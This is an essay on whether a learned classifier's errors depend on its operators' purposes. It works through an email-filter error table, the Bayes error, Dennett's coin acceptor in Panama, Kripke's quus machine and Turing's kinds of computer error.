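# Whether a learned classifier's errors depend on what its operators intend

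## How a classifier's error is counted and what the dispute is about

A learned classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, and that learned to do so from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Email filters, programs that name the object in a photograph and programs that flag suspicious moles are all classifiers. Developers rate them by how often they go wrong. Campolo (2025), in *Loss*, a history of the idea of error in statistics and machine learning, points out how routine this has become. One of the field's best-known papers opens with error rates of 37.5 and 17.0 per cent on pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each labelled with a noun. The program gets one guess per picture for the first figure and five for the second.

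A classifier's error rate can be measured only after somebody has settled what the right answers are. People disagree about whether that standard can come only from the purposes of designers and users or could come from somewhere else, such as the program's training history. Philosophers of technology have argued since the 1980s about what determines an artefact's function, as Manganini (2025) recounts in *Bias and Miscomputation*, and by the 2010s they had extended the argument to computers.

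### How training and testing work

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed an early learned classifier, the Perceptron, in 1957. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes how it worked. The machine read an image of 20 by 20 pixels through 400 photosensors, multiplied each pixel's value by a coefficient and added up the results. It put the image in class 1 if the total was positive and in class −1 otherwise. Every training image had a label, the category that someone has recorded for an example and that training treats as the right answer. Whenever the output differed from the label, a correction rule shifted the coefficients a little. The rule did not use any information about what the two classes were. If Rosenblatt had swapped all the labels, the same rule would have produced a machine that sorted the opposite way and matched its labels just as well.

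Present-day classifiers have far more coefficients, but developers still adjust them to improve a number called the training objective. The natural choice is the share of training examples that the program gets wrong, but minimising that directly is typically too hard computationally, as MIT's *Classification Fundamentals* explains, so developers minimise a more tractable substitute. In a common one, the program gives every category a probability, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the recorded label.

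Cross-entropy loss and the number of errors can rank two classifiers differently. Suppose one version of a two-category classifier gives the right labels of two examples probabilities of 0.51 and 0.51. It gets both right, and its total loss is about 1.35. A second version gives them 0.99 and 0.49. It gets one wrong, but its total loss is only about 0.72. Training to minimise this loss therefore favours the second version, even though it makes more errors.

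A low error on the training examples proves little, since a program could store all of them and look up the answers. Developers therefore keep part of the labelled data out of training as a test set. The test error is the share of these examples that the program gets wrong. It estimates how often the program will err on new inputs from the same source, but it is a poor guide to inputs from other sources, because a finite set of training examples may not determine how the program behaves on them.

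### An error rate on ten messages

The quantity that a test error estimates has a short definition. Write *f* for the classifier, *X* for a random input and *Y* for the right answer that goes with it. The error rate is

$$L(f) = P(f(X) \neq Y),$$

the probability that the output differs from the right answer over a stated distribution, meaning a specification of how often each kind of case turns up. With finitely many cases, one adds up the frequencies of those on which *f(x)* and *y* differ.

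The table below shows an invented email filter that blocks the messages it puts in category 1 and delivers those it puts in category 0. The last three columns give three different sets of right answers.

| | Message | Output *f(x)* | Recipient's view (1 = unwanted) | Employer's view (1 = unwanted) | Bulk mail (1 = sent to many people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colleague's question about a meeting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
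| 2 | Letter from a sister | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Bank clerk's reply to a query | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Dentist's notice of new hours, to all patients | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Shop newsletter the recipient signed up for | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Theatre newsletter the recipient signed up for | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Lottery fraud | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | Fake invoice written for this recipient alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
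| 9 | Advertisement for pills | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | Loan offer to a purchased address list | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | **Wrong outputs** | | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose each message makes up a tenth of the mail. By the recipient's standard, the filter errs on messages 4, 5, 6 and 8, so its error rate is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The employer does not want newsletters at work, so by the employer's standard the same program is right to block messages 5 and 6, and its error rate is 0.2. If category 1 means bulk mail, every output of that program is correct and its error rate is 0.

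Someone has to supply three things that are not in the program's code before the formula yields a number. The first is the categories. MIT's text warns students not to treat outputs such as 0 and 1 as numbers, because they are names of classes, and the code does not settle whether "1" means unwanted mail or bulk mail. The second is the right answers. The recipient and the employer both use the category "unwanted" but disagree about whether newsletters belong in it.

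The error rate also depends on the population of inputs. If notes like message 1 make up 55 per cent of an office's mail and the other nine kinds 5 per cent each, the rate by the recipient's view is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, half what it was, although no output and no right answer has changed. Hardt and Recht concede that even defining a good population is often tricky, because populations change over time and vary with social setting. They give the example of trying to take a random sample of spoken English sentences.

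The bulk-mail column has a perfect score because it was chosen to fit the classifier's outputs after they were known. Any classifier can be given an error rate of 0 this way, by defining the right answer to each input as the classifier's own output. If there are only two categories, reversing those answers makes the error rate 1. An error rate is therefore informative only if there is some reason to prefer one column to the others, and the dispute is about what that reason can be.

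Technical definitions of error do not settle whether a classifier's errors depend on what its operators intend. *A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (Meek, 2016) counts an output as an error when it disagrees with the function "that the teacher wants to teach the machine to implement". *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (Smith, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2018) measures error against a "true" underlying function (the quotation marks are in the original) and does not mention what anyone wants. The two definitions serve the same mathematical purpose. Campolo finds both usages in the history of statistics. In the older sense, which dates from the nineteenth century, error was the distance between a set of measurements and an unknown true value, such as the position of a star. In machine learning, it is the difference between a predicted and a desired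 response. But "desired" is partly an engineer's word for whatever the label records, so the word alone is weak evidence that an output is wrong because of what someone desires.

### Errors that no program could avoid

Some wrong outputs do not come from a defect in the program. Hardt and Recht give the example of predicting the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, using only the number of rings on its shell. The best method is to count the males and females at each number of rings and always predict the larger group. In their simplified data, that means "male" for up to eight rings and "female" for nine or more. The rule still makes many mistakes because the two sexes are close to even at most ring counts. Suppose, for illustration, that 55 of every 100 seven-ringed snails were male. Answering "male" would be wrong for 45 of them, and answering "female" would be wrong for 55.

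The general version takes one more symbol. Let η(*x*) be the probability that the right answer is 1 given the input *x*. A classifier that outputs 0 for *x* errs with probability η(*x*), and one that outputs 1 errs with probability 1 − η(*x*), so the best possible choice errs with the smaller of the two. The average of that smaller number over the population is the irreducible error, which textbooks call the Bayes error:

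$$L^* = \mathbb{E}[\min\{\eta(X),\, 1-\eta(X)\}].$$

For the seven-ringed snails, the smaller number is 0.45. "Irreducible" here means irreducible given these inputs. Measuring the length of the shell as well may lower the bound, and dissecting the snail would presumably reduce it to zero.

When error is irreducible, two snails with seven rings may need different answers. Whether "male" is wrong depends on a fact about the individual snail that the ring count does not contain, so an output can be wrong even when the program works as well as any program could. Manganini describes a similar case, in which an adequately trained face-recognition system labels a man with pronounced feminine features as a woman. Arguably, the system performs the right function but gives a wrong answer. Someone might therefore have a theory of wrong outputs without a theory of malfunction, or the reverse.

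### What could make an output wrong

A standard of correctness determines which output is right for a given input. There are at least five candidate standards, and message 5, the shop newsletter that the filter blocks, is a good example for comparing them.

The most obvious standard is the intended task, the sorting that people want the program to perform. If the recipient's wishes count, blocking the newsletter is an error. But a classifier's designer, its users and its operator (the person or organisation that puts it to use) usually each have wishes about it. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) considers several definitions of a working AI product and finds problems with each. It argues that fitness for the intended use is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible, that a product may live up to the vendor's claims and still not solve the problem at hand, and that "meeting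 stakeholder expectations" is so broad that it includes ethical concerns well beyond performance. Manganini describes a pair of traffic lights with a fault that keeps both of them red for a few extra seconds. Pedestrians learn to cross in the gap, so they think the lights ought to have the delay that the designer considers a glitch. Intentions can also lack the detail needed to settle a case. *Learning by Design* (2021) observes that the task a learning program has to master is typically under-specified.

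Labels are more definite, since anyone can read them off a file. If an annotator recorded 0 for message 5, the block was an error. If nobody labelled a message, the file has no label to check the classifier's decision against. Annotators also make mistakes, so *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labels as measurements that contain error, which makes sense only if there is something beyond the labels that they can measure wrongly. Meek gives a small example in which two objects are labelled 1 and 0, and the program has no feature that distinguishes them. The teacher may have wanted a 1 for both and mislabelled the second, or both labels may be right and the program may lack a feature it needs. The data and the program are identical in both cases, so one has to ask the teacher.

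A third possible standard is the training objective. It appeals to anyone who wants a standard independent of purposes, because it can be computed without knowing what the categories are for. But it is computed from labels, so it shares their gaps, and the case of the two program versions showed that a program can score better and still give more wrong answers.

Another standard comes from the philosophy of biology. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the stock example of the heart, whose function is to pump blood because natural selection favoured hearts for doing so. Some philosophers explain the content of mental states in the same way, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the idea to language models. On this proposal, training is a form of artificial selection, and the function of a set of weights (the network's coefficients) is its role in reducing the training objective.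 Training would then give the filter a function, but this leaves open whether that function is to block unwanted mail or to block bulk mail.

The fifth candidate uses only the system's own behaviour. Suppose the filter blocks the newsletter but delivers it after someone adds a blank line. An observer with no labels could notice that something is wrong. A program that forecasts the next event could likewise fail by the standard of its own forecast. But a classifier is a function, and a function cannot contradict itself on a single input. To call the two answers inconsistent, the observer needs a reason to think that a blank line should make no difference.

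### Purposes as causes and purposes as what makes an output wrong

All of these standards exist partly because of people's purposes. Somebody wanted a filter, paid for the labels and picked the objective. It does not follow that an output is wrong because of what somebody wants. A purpose may explain only why a standard exists, or it may also be what makes the output wrong.

Manganini's survey of theories of artefacts includes a case on which the evolutionary and intentionalist theories disagree. On the evolutionary theory, the function of a kind of artefact is the effect that has kept people reproducing it. A designer who discards failed copies exerts selection pressure, so intentions can help cause a function, but they don't define it. A critic can therefore argue that the true function of high-heeled shoes is to oppress their wearers by limiting their movements, whatever the designers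 intended. Intentionalists hold that an artefact has a function only if someone intends it to, so they cannot accept this argument if nobody ever had that aim.

Suppose two offices each train a filter only on examples like messages 1, 2, 3, 7, 9 and 10 of the ten, on which "unwanted" and "bulk" agree. One office wants to stop unwanted mail, and the other wants to stop bulk mail because it is short of storage. They happen to write identical label files and run identical training, so their filters are identical. A newsletter that its recipient wants arrives at both offices, and both filters block it. If an office's purpose determines what counts as an error, the first filter has erred and the second has not. If the labels, the objective or the training history determines it, any verdict on one filter also applies to the other, because the filters share all three. There may also be no verdict.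 Could a stranger who had the program, the label file and the training records, but didn't know what either office wanted, say whether blocking the newsletter was a mistake?

Asking what happens when a designer dies or changes her mind is less useful, because a defender of purposes can reply that the original intention still sets the standard. Categories about wishes also cause confusion. Everyone can accept that whether a message is unwanted depends on what its recipient wants, much as the accuracy of an election forecast depends on how people vote. The dispute is about the purposes that would make category 1 mean "unwanted" in the first place.

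One answer is that a classifier has errors only relative to somebody's purposes. This fits the view that a program's outputs have derived intentionality, meaning that comes from people. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) contrasts derived intentionality with meaning inherent in a system itself. Defenders of this answer must explain whose purposes count when the designer, operator and users disagree, and how purposes determine the correct classification of inputs that none of these people considered.

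Those who think that errors are facts about the program and its training must show that the training history singles out one way of sorting when the examples fit two. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly requires any theory of representation to explain how an internal state can have a determinate content when it is also causally connected to cases of error. Those who think errors are such facts must also identify that content without tacitly relying on the intentions that shaped the data, and explain why a departure from it is a failure and not merely a difference.

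A middle position holds that people's purposes determine what a category means, and facts then determine whether each item belongs in it. Once somebody has decided that category 1 means "male" or "bulk mail", anyone can check each case by looking at the snail's anatomy or the number of addressees. This view is persuasive in the snail example. But its defenders still have to explain how much of the error belongs to the program when people can choose what the category means, since the choice of column alone lowered the error rate in the table from 0.4 to 0.

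## Dennett's coin acceptor: the same machine with two sets of errors

The American philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett devised an example in which a machine's mistakes change although nothing inside the machine does. It comes from "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", a chapter of his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) retell it almost word for word in the encyclopedia article *Intentionality*.

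Dennett's machine is the coin tester in a soft-drink vending machine. Engineers designed it by hand, so it is not a learned classifier. But it sorts every object put in the slot into "accept" or "reject", and people say that it sometimes makes errors.

### From America to Panama

Dennett calls the device a two-bitser, after "two bits", American slang for 25 cents. When a customer inserts a US quarter, the device normally goes into a physical state that he labels Q and accepts the coin. It is natural to say that Q means "this is a US quarter", though Dennett keeps "means" in quotation marks. Sometimes a slug (a worthless metal disc) also puts the device into Q, and sometimes a good quarter does not.

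An engineer who understood the sensor could predict many of these cases. Dennett supposes that objects of a certain kind, K, reliably trip it. The same physical laws then explain why a slug of kind K leads to Q and why a quarter does. A full physical account of the device would cover both events without marking either as a mistake. If slugs of kind K became common, the owners would pay for a better sensor. Until then they sensibly keep the crude one, since no sensor is foolproof and a few lost drinks cost less than an upgrade.

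According to Dennett, the device is a quarter detector that slugs can fool, rather than a quarter-or-slug detector that works perfectly, only because of "the shared intention of the device's designers, builders, owners, users".

Dennett then imagines someone shipping the device to Panama. A coin dealer had told him that standard vending machines could not distinguish US quarters from the quarter-balboas that Panama minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck the balboas from the same stock. The two coins have different designs but the same weight, thickness, diameter and material. In a Panamanian drinks machine, the device accepts quarter-balboas just as it would have in the United States, where they counted as slugs. In Panama they are the right coins, and US quarters are the slugs.

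Shared intentions cannot settle when the change happens, because the American designer and the Panamanian owner want different things. Dennett takes his answer from the philosopher Ruth Millikan's idea of a proper function, which is what a thing is for, as determined by the effects for which it or its ancestors were selected. If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama chose the device because it accepts balboas, it is right the first time it accepts one, even if a counter inside still shows the total from its ten years in America. If the device reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a balboa means nothing. Once somebody notices that it is useful and gives it the new job, its later acceptances are correct.

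Dennett's example partly answers the question of whose purposes count. When a new operator takes over a device, their purposes replace the designer's. But this doesn't settle cases where two people operate the same machine at the same time and disagree about what it should accept.

### A thousand coins and three error counts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers insert 900 US quarters, 60 quarter-balboas and 40 slugs. The device accepts 890 of the quarters, 58 of the quarter-balboas and 30 of the slugs.

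| Object | Inserted | Accepted | Rejected | Errors by the US standard | Errors by the Panamanian standard | Errors by "whatever trips the sensor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | 900 | 890 | 10 | 10 | 890 | 0 |
| Quarter-balboa | 60 | 58 | 2 | 58 | 2 | 0 |
| Slug | 40 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 978 | 22 | **98** | **922** | **0** |

By the US standard, the device should accept quarters and reject everything else. It wrongly rejects 10 quarters and wrongly accepts 58 balboas and 30 slugs, for a total of 98 errors, or 9.8 per cent. By the Panamanian standard, it should accept only balboas, so it makes 890 + 2 + 30 = 922 errors, or 92.2 per cent. Switching standards changes whether the device's response counts as an error for every genuine coin, but not for any slug. Dennett mentions that a quarter-balboa was worth exactly 25 US cents, so an owner might be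 happy with either coin. By that owner's standard, the device makes 10 + 2 + 30 = 42 errors.

The figure of 922 comes from a mostly American mix of coins, so it does not show that the device would be useless in Panama. If Panamanian customers inserted 900 balboas, 60 quarters and 40 slugs, and the device accepted the same share of each as before, it would reject 30 balboas and accept about 59 quarters and 30 slugs, making about 119 errors. Moving a classifier usually changes both the standard and the mix of inputs. Dennett's point is about the standard alone, so the table keeps the mix fixed.

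The last column contains no errors because its standard is defined to match the outputs, like the bulk-mail column for the email filter. Philosophers call the general difficulty the disjunction problem, because anyone can redescribe an apparent mistake as the correct detection of "this or that".

A standard stated in physical terms can differ from what the device actually accepts. The standard could be that the device should accept all and only the discs whose weight, thickness, diameter and material fall within certain limits. If the device then rejected a worn quarter within those limits, that would be an error, and anyone with a scale and a ruler could check it. But many sets of limits are possible, and the laws of physics do not favour any of them. Dennett thinks people move from "disc of such a weight and size" to "quarter" by considering why anybody would build such a sensor and what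 a better one would cost.

### Derived and original intentionality

In philosophy, intentionality means aboutness and has little to do with doing something on purpose. Dennett and Haugeland explain that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is about Napoleon because people use it to express their beliefs about him, so it has only derived intentionality. Many philosophers hold that the beliefs themselves have original intentionality, which does not depend on anyone else's purposes.

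The idea of derived intentionality extends easily from sentences to machines, by a line of thought that Dennett and Haugeland call persuasive but "not really an argument". In this line of thought, an encyclopedia contains information only because people designed it for their use. If someone puts the text into a computer that answers questions, naive users may think the computer understands them, but it is still a tool. A chess program is also a tool or a toy, even though it has the goal of beating its opponent and some of its internal states are about positions on the board.

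John Searle, who famously argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, accepts the conclusion. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (Nanay, 2006) describes his view that a computer's intentionality is parasitic on its programmer's, while ours is not parasitic on anyone's, as one of the most influential arguments against thinking computers. Jerry Fodor, who defended the idea that thought takes place in an inner language, agreed with Searle on this point, though they disagreed about a great deal else. In 1985, Dennett suggested to Fodor and some colleagues that they begin a discussion of error with a vending machine that accepts a slug. Fodor immediately said that the case was irrelevant because Searle was right about artefacts.

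Dennett, Searle and Fodor therefore agree about the two-bitser, and Saul Kripke says much the same of calculating machines. The dispute is about people. Dennett imagines that Jones looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Somebody then takes him to a planet where the animals that look like horses are a different species, which Dennett calls schmorses. When Jones sees one, he might wrongly believe that it is a horse or rightly believe that it is a schmorse. Believers in original intentionality say there is a fact about which belief he has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett says Jones's case is like the two-bitser's first day in Panama.

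Philosophers with opposed theories of the mind all accept that the coin acceptor errs only relative to somebody's purposes. For classifiers' errors, this agreement matters more than the point on which they differ. But the agreement concerns a hand-built machine with one crude sensor. Fodor considered the case too obvious to need discussion, so his agreement is little evidence about more complicated artefacts.

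### The survival robot

Dennett thinks people are no exception, and he uses a thought experiment to make this plausible. A woman wants to see the twenty-fifth century, but she can live that long only by lying unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. She cannot count on her descendants to look after the capsule, and if she puts it in a fixed building, somebody may build a motorway through the site. So she builds a giant robot to carry it.

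The robot has to find energy and avoid danger for four centuries. Since its owner is asleep, it has to make its own plans and may have to compete or form alliances with robots that carry other sleepers. To save money, she makes it only as good at telling things apart as it will probably need to be, just as the vending-machine company buys a cheap sensor. Unlike the two-bitser, the robot can monitor its own internal states and report what it takes them to mean. Its plans can also go badly wrong, and Dennett allows that another robot might talk it into abandoning its mission.

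If artefacts have only derived intentionality, the robot's plans and reports mean something only because it exists to protect a sleeper. Dennett points out that biologists describe people in a similar way. Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines that preserve their genes, so if the robot's meanings are derived for that reason, ours are too.

Dennett himself asks how real meaning could come from genes, which do not think and have purposes only in a manner of speaking. He answers that it comes from natural selection. Selection favoured hearts because they circulate blood, not because of the rhythm of their beating, so there is a reason animals have hearts, although nobody ever had that reason in mind. In his view, human meaning comes from a long history of such reasons. He says that a shopping list in someone's head and one on paper both get their meaning from a larger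 scheme of purposes.

The argument depends on the premise that the robot means nothing of its own. Readers who find this incredible of a machine that can plan, negotiate and explain itself for four hundred years can attribute original intentionality to the robot as well as to people. Fred Dretske took roughly this position, on the condition that the robot had learned from its surroundings.

### Functions with no fact behind them

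People often know what an organ or a device is for, but sometimes two accounts of its function both have good support. Dennett says that in those cases there is no fact about which account is right, because there is no manual that states the true purposes of evolution's products. Since he thinks that what a state means depends on what it is for, he concludes that some questions about meaning have no answer either.

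Dennett gives the example of a tribe whose word "glug" refers to an invisible, explosive gas in their marshes. All the gas they have met so far was methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, and they call it glug. They are mistaken if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon. They know no chemistry, and nothing they have said or done favours one meaning over the other. Dennett thinks the question of which meaning is correct has no answer.

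Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, agrees with Dennett that functions come from selection but thinks he exaggerates their indeterminacy. She argues that poor evidence about a history does not make the history itself indeterminate. Selection pressures can conflict, as in the peacock's tail, which is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. A trait can also pass from one function to another, but she considers any indeterminacy during the change temporary and uninteresting. She thinks selection usually favours both functions for a while. Such unclear cases are local and do not make other functions unclear. The two-bitser's debut in Panama looks like one of these brief transitions, so it is a weak basis for doubting that the device had a definite function during its ten years in America.

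Dennett's position on artefacts is more complicated than the coin example suggests. Later in the chapter, he imagines someone who sets out to make a pocket watch and produces something useless as a watch but superb as a paperweight. He does not think the maker's intention settles what it is. In his view, even the Pepsi franchise-holder's choice needs interpreting, since the franchise-holder may be a fool. He suggests looking instead at what a thing is good at. But the two-bitser is equally good at detecting quarters and balboas, so we cannot tell from its abilities alone which it is supposed to detect. Dennett can make the two passages consistent by treating people's intentions as evidence that an interpreter weighs together with the device's abilities, but then intentions would no longer settle by themselves which outputs are errors, as they do in the first passage.

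### Replies from Searle and later critics

Searle denies that natural selection has purposes from which human meaning could derive. Beliefs can be true or false and reasoning can be good or bad, so any account of them must include standards. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he wrote that there is nothing normative or purposeful about Darwinian evolution and that Darwin's great achievement was to take purpose out of biology. *Assigning Function* (2006), a critical blog post about his work on social institutions, gives his example that the heart pumps blood as a matter of causal fact, but observers label this its "function" based on what they value. On this view, a diseased heart malfunctions only relative to an interest in staying alive.

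If Searle is right, the comparison between robots and people fails, because only the robot had an engineer who wanted something. But his reply makes it harder to find a standard for classifiers that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. If natural selection creates no standards, it is difficult to see why adjusting coefficients in training would.

In *Defending Non-Derived Content*, Aizawa and Adams (2006) separate four claims that Dennett appears to make: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality does not exist. They argue that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile, since it makes little sense to say that humans have only derived intentionality if the distinction is unreal. Dennett also writes that if anything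 has original intentionality, natural selection does, which keeps the distinction and changes only what falls on each side. Aizawa and Adams add that even if human development produces innate representations, genes do not use them, whereas the vending-machine company uses state Q to decide whether to release a drink.

Nanay objects to Dennett's appeal to natural selection. When a designer makes a corkscrew to open bottles, that is enough to explain why it, or another of the same type, has that function. But selection favoured past hearts, so Dennett needs a reason to count a heart beating today as the same type of thing. Defining hearts by their function of pumping blood would be circular, because that function is what needs explaining. Defining them by shape would exclude malformed hearts. Common descent does not work either, since an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg have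 a common origin but are different types of limb. Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which ours is not, but he does not claim to have shown that computers cannot think.

None of these three replies disputes what Dennett says about the coin acceptor, but Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who sided with Dennett on most questions about the mind, does find fault with the example. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he notes that an animal's evolutionary history is a fact about its origins, while the owners' wishes are not facts about the machine's origins. That is why the machine's errors can change overnight in Panama, unlike an individual animal's.

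He also thinks the machine is too simple to show anything about error. If we ignore the owners, we can say that the machine makes no errors without having to say the same of animals. Even a thermostat does something to reach a certain temperature, but a vending machine does nothing to get coins into its slot. If its goal were to get rid of bottles, every coin that tripped the sensor would serve that goal equally well.

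Bennett argues that one can often identify an animal's errors without appealing to evolution or to an owner. Suppose an animal usually catches flies but sometimes snaps up a fly-sized piece of bark blown past by the wind. If it has other ways of catching flies and ignores every other chance to eat bark, it is reasonable to say that it mistook the bark for a fly, rather than that it wants small dark objects and made no error. This judgement relies on the rest of the animal's behaviour. A classifier that only accepts or rejects coins, or a program that only sorts email, has no other behaviour to consult, so Bennett's method gives no reason to think that it makes errors independently of what people want from it.

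Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replied that he had deliberately chosen a simple device so that everybody would agree that there is no deep fact about which rejections are errors and that the answer depends on the users' purposes. His opponents then have to say what about more complicated systems brings in a different principle. Dennett also denied that anyone is obliged to solve the problem of error, for vending machines or for anything else, since one can always describe a system in purely physical terms. In his view, people talk about errors because it helps them, for instance when designing a better coin sensor.

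### An acceptor trained on sample coins

Engineers could also train a coin acceptor. Suppose they build a device that measures weight, diameter and electrical conductivity, and feed it 500 US quarters labeled "accept" and 500 slugs labeled "reject". A correction rule like the Perceptron's adjusts the device's coefficients. After training, the device accepts nearly all quarters. It also accepts nearly all balboas when somebody takes it to Panama, although the training sample contained none.

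Training removes one of Bennett's complaints. The labelled coins are part of the device's history, much as evolution is part of an animal's, and a new owner cannot change them. Someone could hold that because quarters shaped the device, it errs whenever it accepts a balboa, even if the owner is delighted. Training also avoids Nanay's problem about types, because the device that the engineers adjusted is the same one that later sorts the coins. Nanay thought it increasingly promising to deny that computers have only derived intentionality, since some successful systems acquire impressive abilities without built-in routines. But learning an ability this way is different from acquiring a standard for judging its use. The trained device can tell many slugs from quarters, but this does not settle whether it should accept balboas.

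The sample fits "quarter", "quarter or balboa" and "disc with these measurements" equally well, so the trained device is in the same position as the tribe that has met only methane. A defender of the training history can reply that whoever sorted the coins labeled them by looking at the designs on their faces, and would have put a balboa in the other pile. A stranger might learn this fact about the training from a video of the sorting. But the sorter looked at the faces because somebody wanted a quarter detector, and the device never received any information about the designs.

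Dennett had said that a chess program might "think" it should bring its queen out early, although it contains no such instruction. Millikan answers that this depends on whether the habit follows logically from the program's design or is only a causal by-product, a distinction that may help here. Her example is her own digestive system, which was designed to digest chips and chocolate mousse because they are food, even though evolution never selected for digesting them in particular. Accepting balboas is likewise part of the acceptor's design if training selected it for detecting discs with certain measurements, but a by-product if training selected it for detecting quarters. The distinction doesn't settle which description of the training is correct.

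Suppose the Panamanian owner now trains the device again, this time on 500 balboas labelled "accept" and 500 slugs labelled "reject". If it already gives the labelled answer for all 1,000, the rule makes no corrections and every coefficient stays the same. Dennett could treat this as selection, because the owner tested the device for a new job and kept it. The case is harder for someone who thinks that errors depend on how training shaped the device, since the second round did not change it. They could say that the standard has not changed either, so the device still errs on every balboa it accepts. Or they could say that the second round did change the standard, because the rule would have adjusted the device if it had rejected a balboa. A stranger could work that out from the rule and the labels without asking the owner. But the stranger would still need to know why a coin's label is the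 right answer for that coin, rather than just the signal the owner happened to use for adjusting the device.

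## Kripke's adding machine and whether software can malfunction

The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a stranger cannot work out what a machine should do just by watching it, without asking its owner, even if the machine only adds. He makes the argument in a few pages of *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a short book about what makes it true that a person means one thing by a word and not another.

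### An adding machine and a melted wire

Kripke starts with a person who has never added a number as large as 57. She works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every sum she has done so far fits quus as well as addition. The sceptic asks what fact about her would make it true that she meant addition, not how she can be sure that she did.

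Someone might build an adding machine and say that she means whatever function it computes. Kripke raises two difficulties. First, the machine can accept only finitely many numbers, because others are too long for it, and infinitely many functions agree with addition on the numbers it accepts. Second, the machine can break down. If a wire melts or a gear slips, it may answer 68 + 57 with 113. Its owner will call that a malfunction, but a full record of the machine's behaviour includes the 113, and nothing in the record makes it wrong. A designer might even have intended the wire to melt, as makers of household fuses do. Kripke concludes that whether and when a machine malfunctions is well defined only in terms of the program its designer stipulated.

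This gives only limited support to the view that errors depend on designers. The designer is a person too, so the sceptic can ask what makes it true that she intended an adding machine and not a quus machine. Kripke's answer, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is that no fact about an individual considered alone settles this, and that talk of right and wrong answers depends on a community whose members check and correct one another. If he is right, a lone designer's intention is no firmer a standard than the machine's behaviour. Anyone who traces a classifier's errors to its operator's purposes must assume that people can agree on what the operator asked for.

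### What a machine would do in ideal conditions

Some philosophers, called dispositionalists, reply that the function a machine should compute is the one it would compute in ideal conditions, with enough memory and no melted wires, whatever its past behaviour. Similarly, a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Kripke considers this reply for people and points out that nobody knows how a person would answer if surgeons gave her enough extra brain matter to add enormous numbers. She might go mad. If the ideal conditions are the ones in which she would carry out her intention, the dispositionalist has assumed that there is a fact about what she intends.

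The reply also fails for a machine that runs out of digits, because the machine's parts do not settle whether a longer display would perfect it or turn it into a different machine. Suppose a calculator holds eight digits and drops the ninth, so that 99,999,999 + 1 gives 0. With a longer display it would show 100,000,000, which suggests that the 0 was an error. But a car's mileage counter also rolls over to zero, and a clock is not wrong to show one o'clock two hours after eleven. An engineer who wanted a counter that rolls over would regard the extra digit as damage.

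Melted wires seem easier for a dispositionalist to handle, because an engineer can state good operating conditions in volts and degrees, and an occasional breakdown differs from what the machine does the rest of the time. But suppose the factory cut one gear wrongly, so the machine never carries. It answers 38 + 25 with 53 every time, even in a cool room at the right voltage. The dispositionalist must either accept 53 as the right answer or add a correctly cut gear to the list of ideal conditions, which requires knowing what the gear is for. Appealing to ideal conditions can therefore pick out intermittent faults but not built-in mistakes. Most of a classifier's mistakes are built in. The email filter that blocks message 5, the shop newsletter, will normally block it every time.

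Kripke's point about finiteness matters less for classifiers. If each of the Perceptron's 400 photosensors registered only black or white, there would be a finite number of possible images (2⁴⁰⁰), and the coefficients would determine an output for each. Someone who didn't know what the operators intended could calculate the output for any image and still have no reason to call any output wrong.

### Turing's two kinds of error and the role of a specification

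Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) had already distinguished two kinds of computer error. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how it was designed to. Philosophers usually discuss idealised machines, which by definition have no such faults. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine's output is false, which is possible only if someone has attached a meaning to the output. Turing's examples were a machine that repeatedly typed "0 = 1" and one that drew conclusions by scientific induction, a method that he said we must expect to give wrong results occasionally. The second example fits a learned classifier fairly well. If a program calls a female abalone male while running exactly as designed, it makes an error of conclusion but not of functioning.

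The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* defines errors of conclusion differently from Turing, as cases in which a correctly running machine fails at the task people wanted it to do. If a designer wanted a machine to type "0 = 1" and it did, the output would be an error by Turing's wording because it is false, but not by the encyclopedia's because it is what the designer wanted. For a classifier, Turing's reading leaves people to define the categories, while the encyclopedia's makes what counts as an error depend entirely on what people want.

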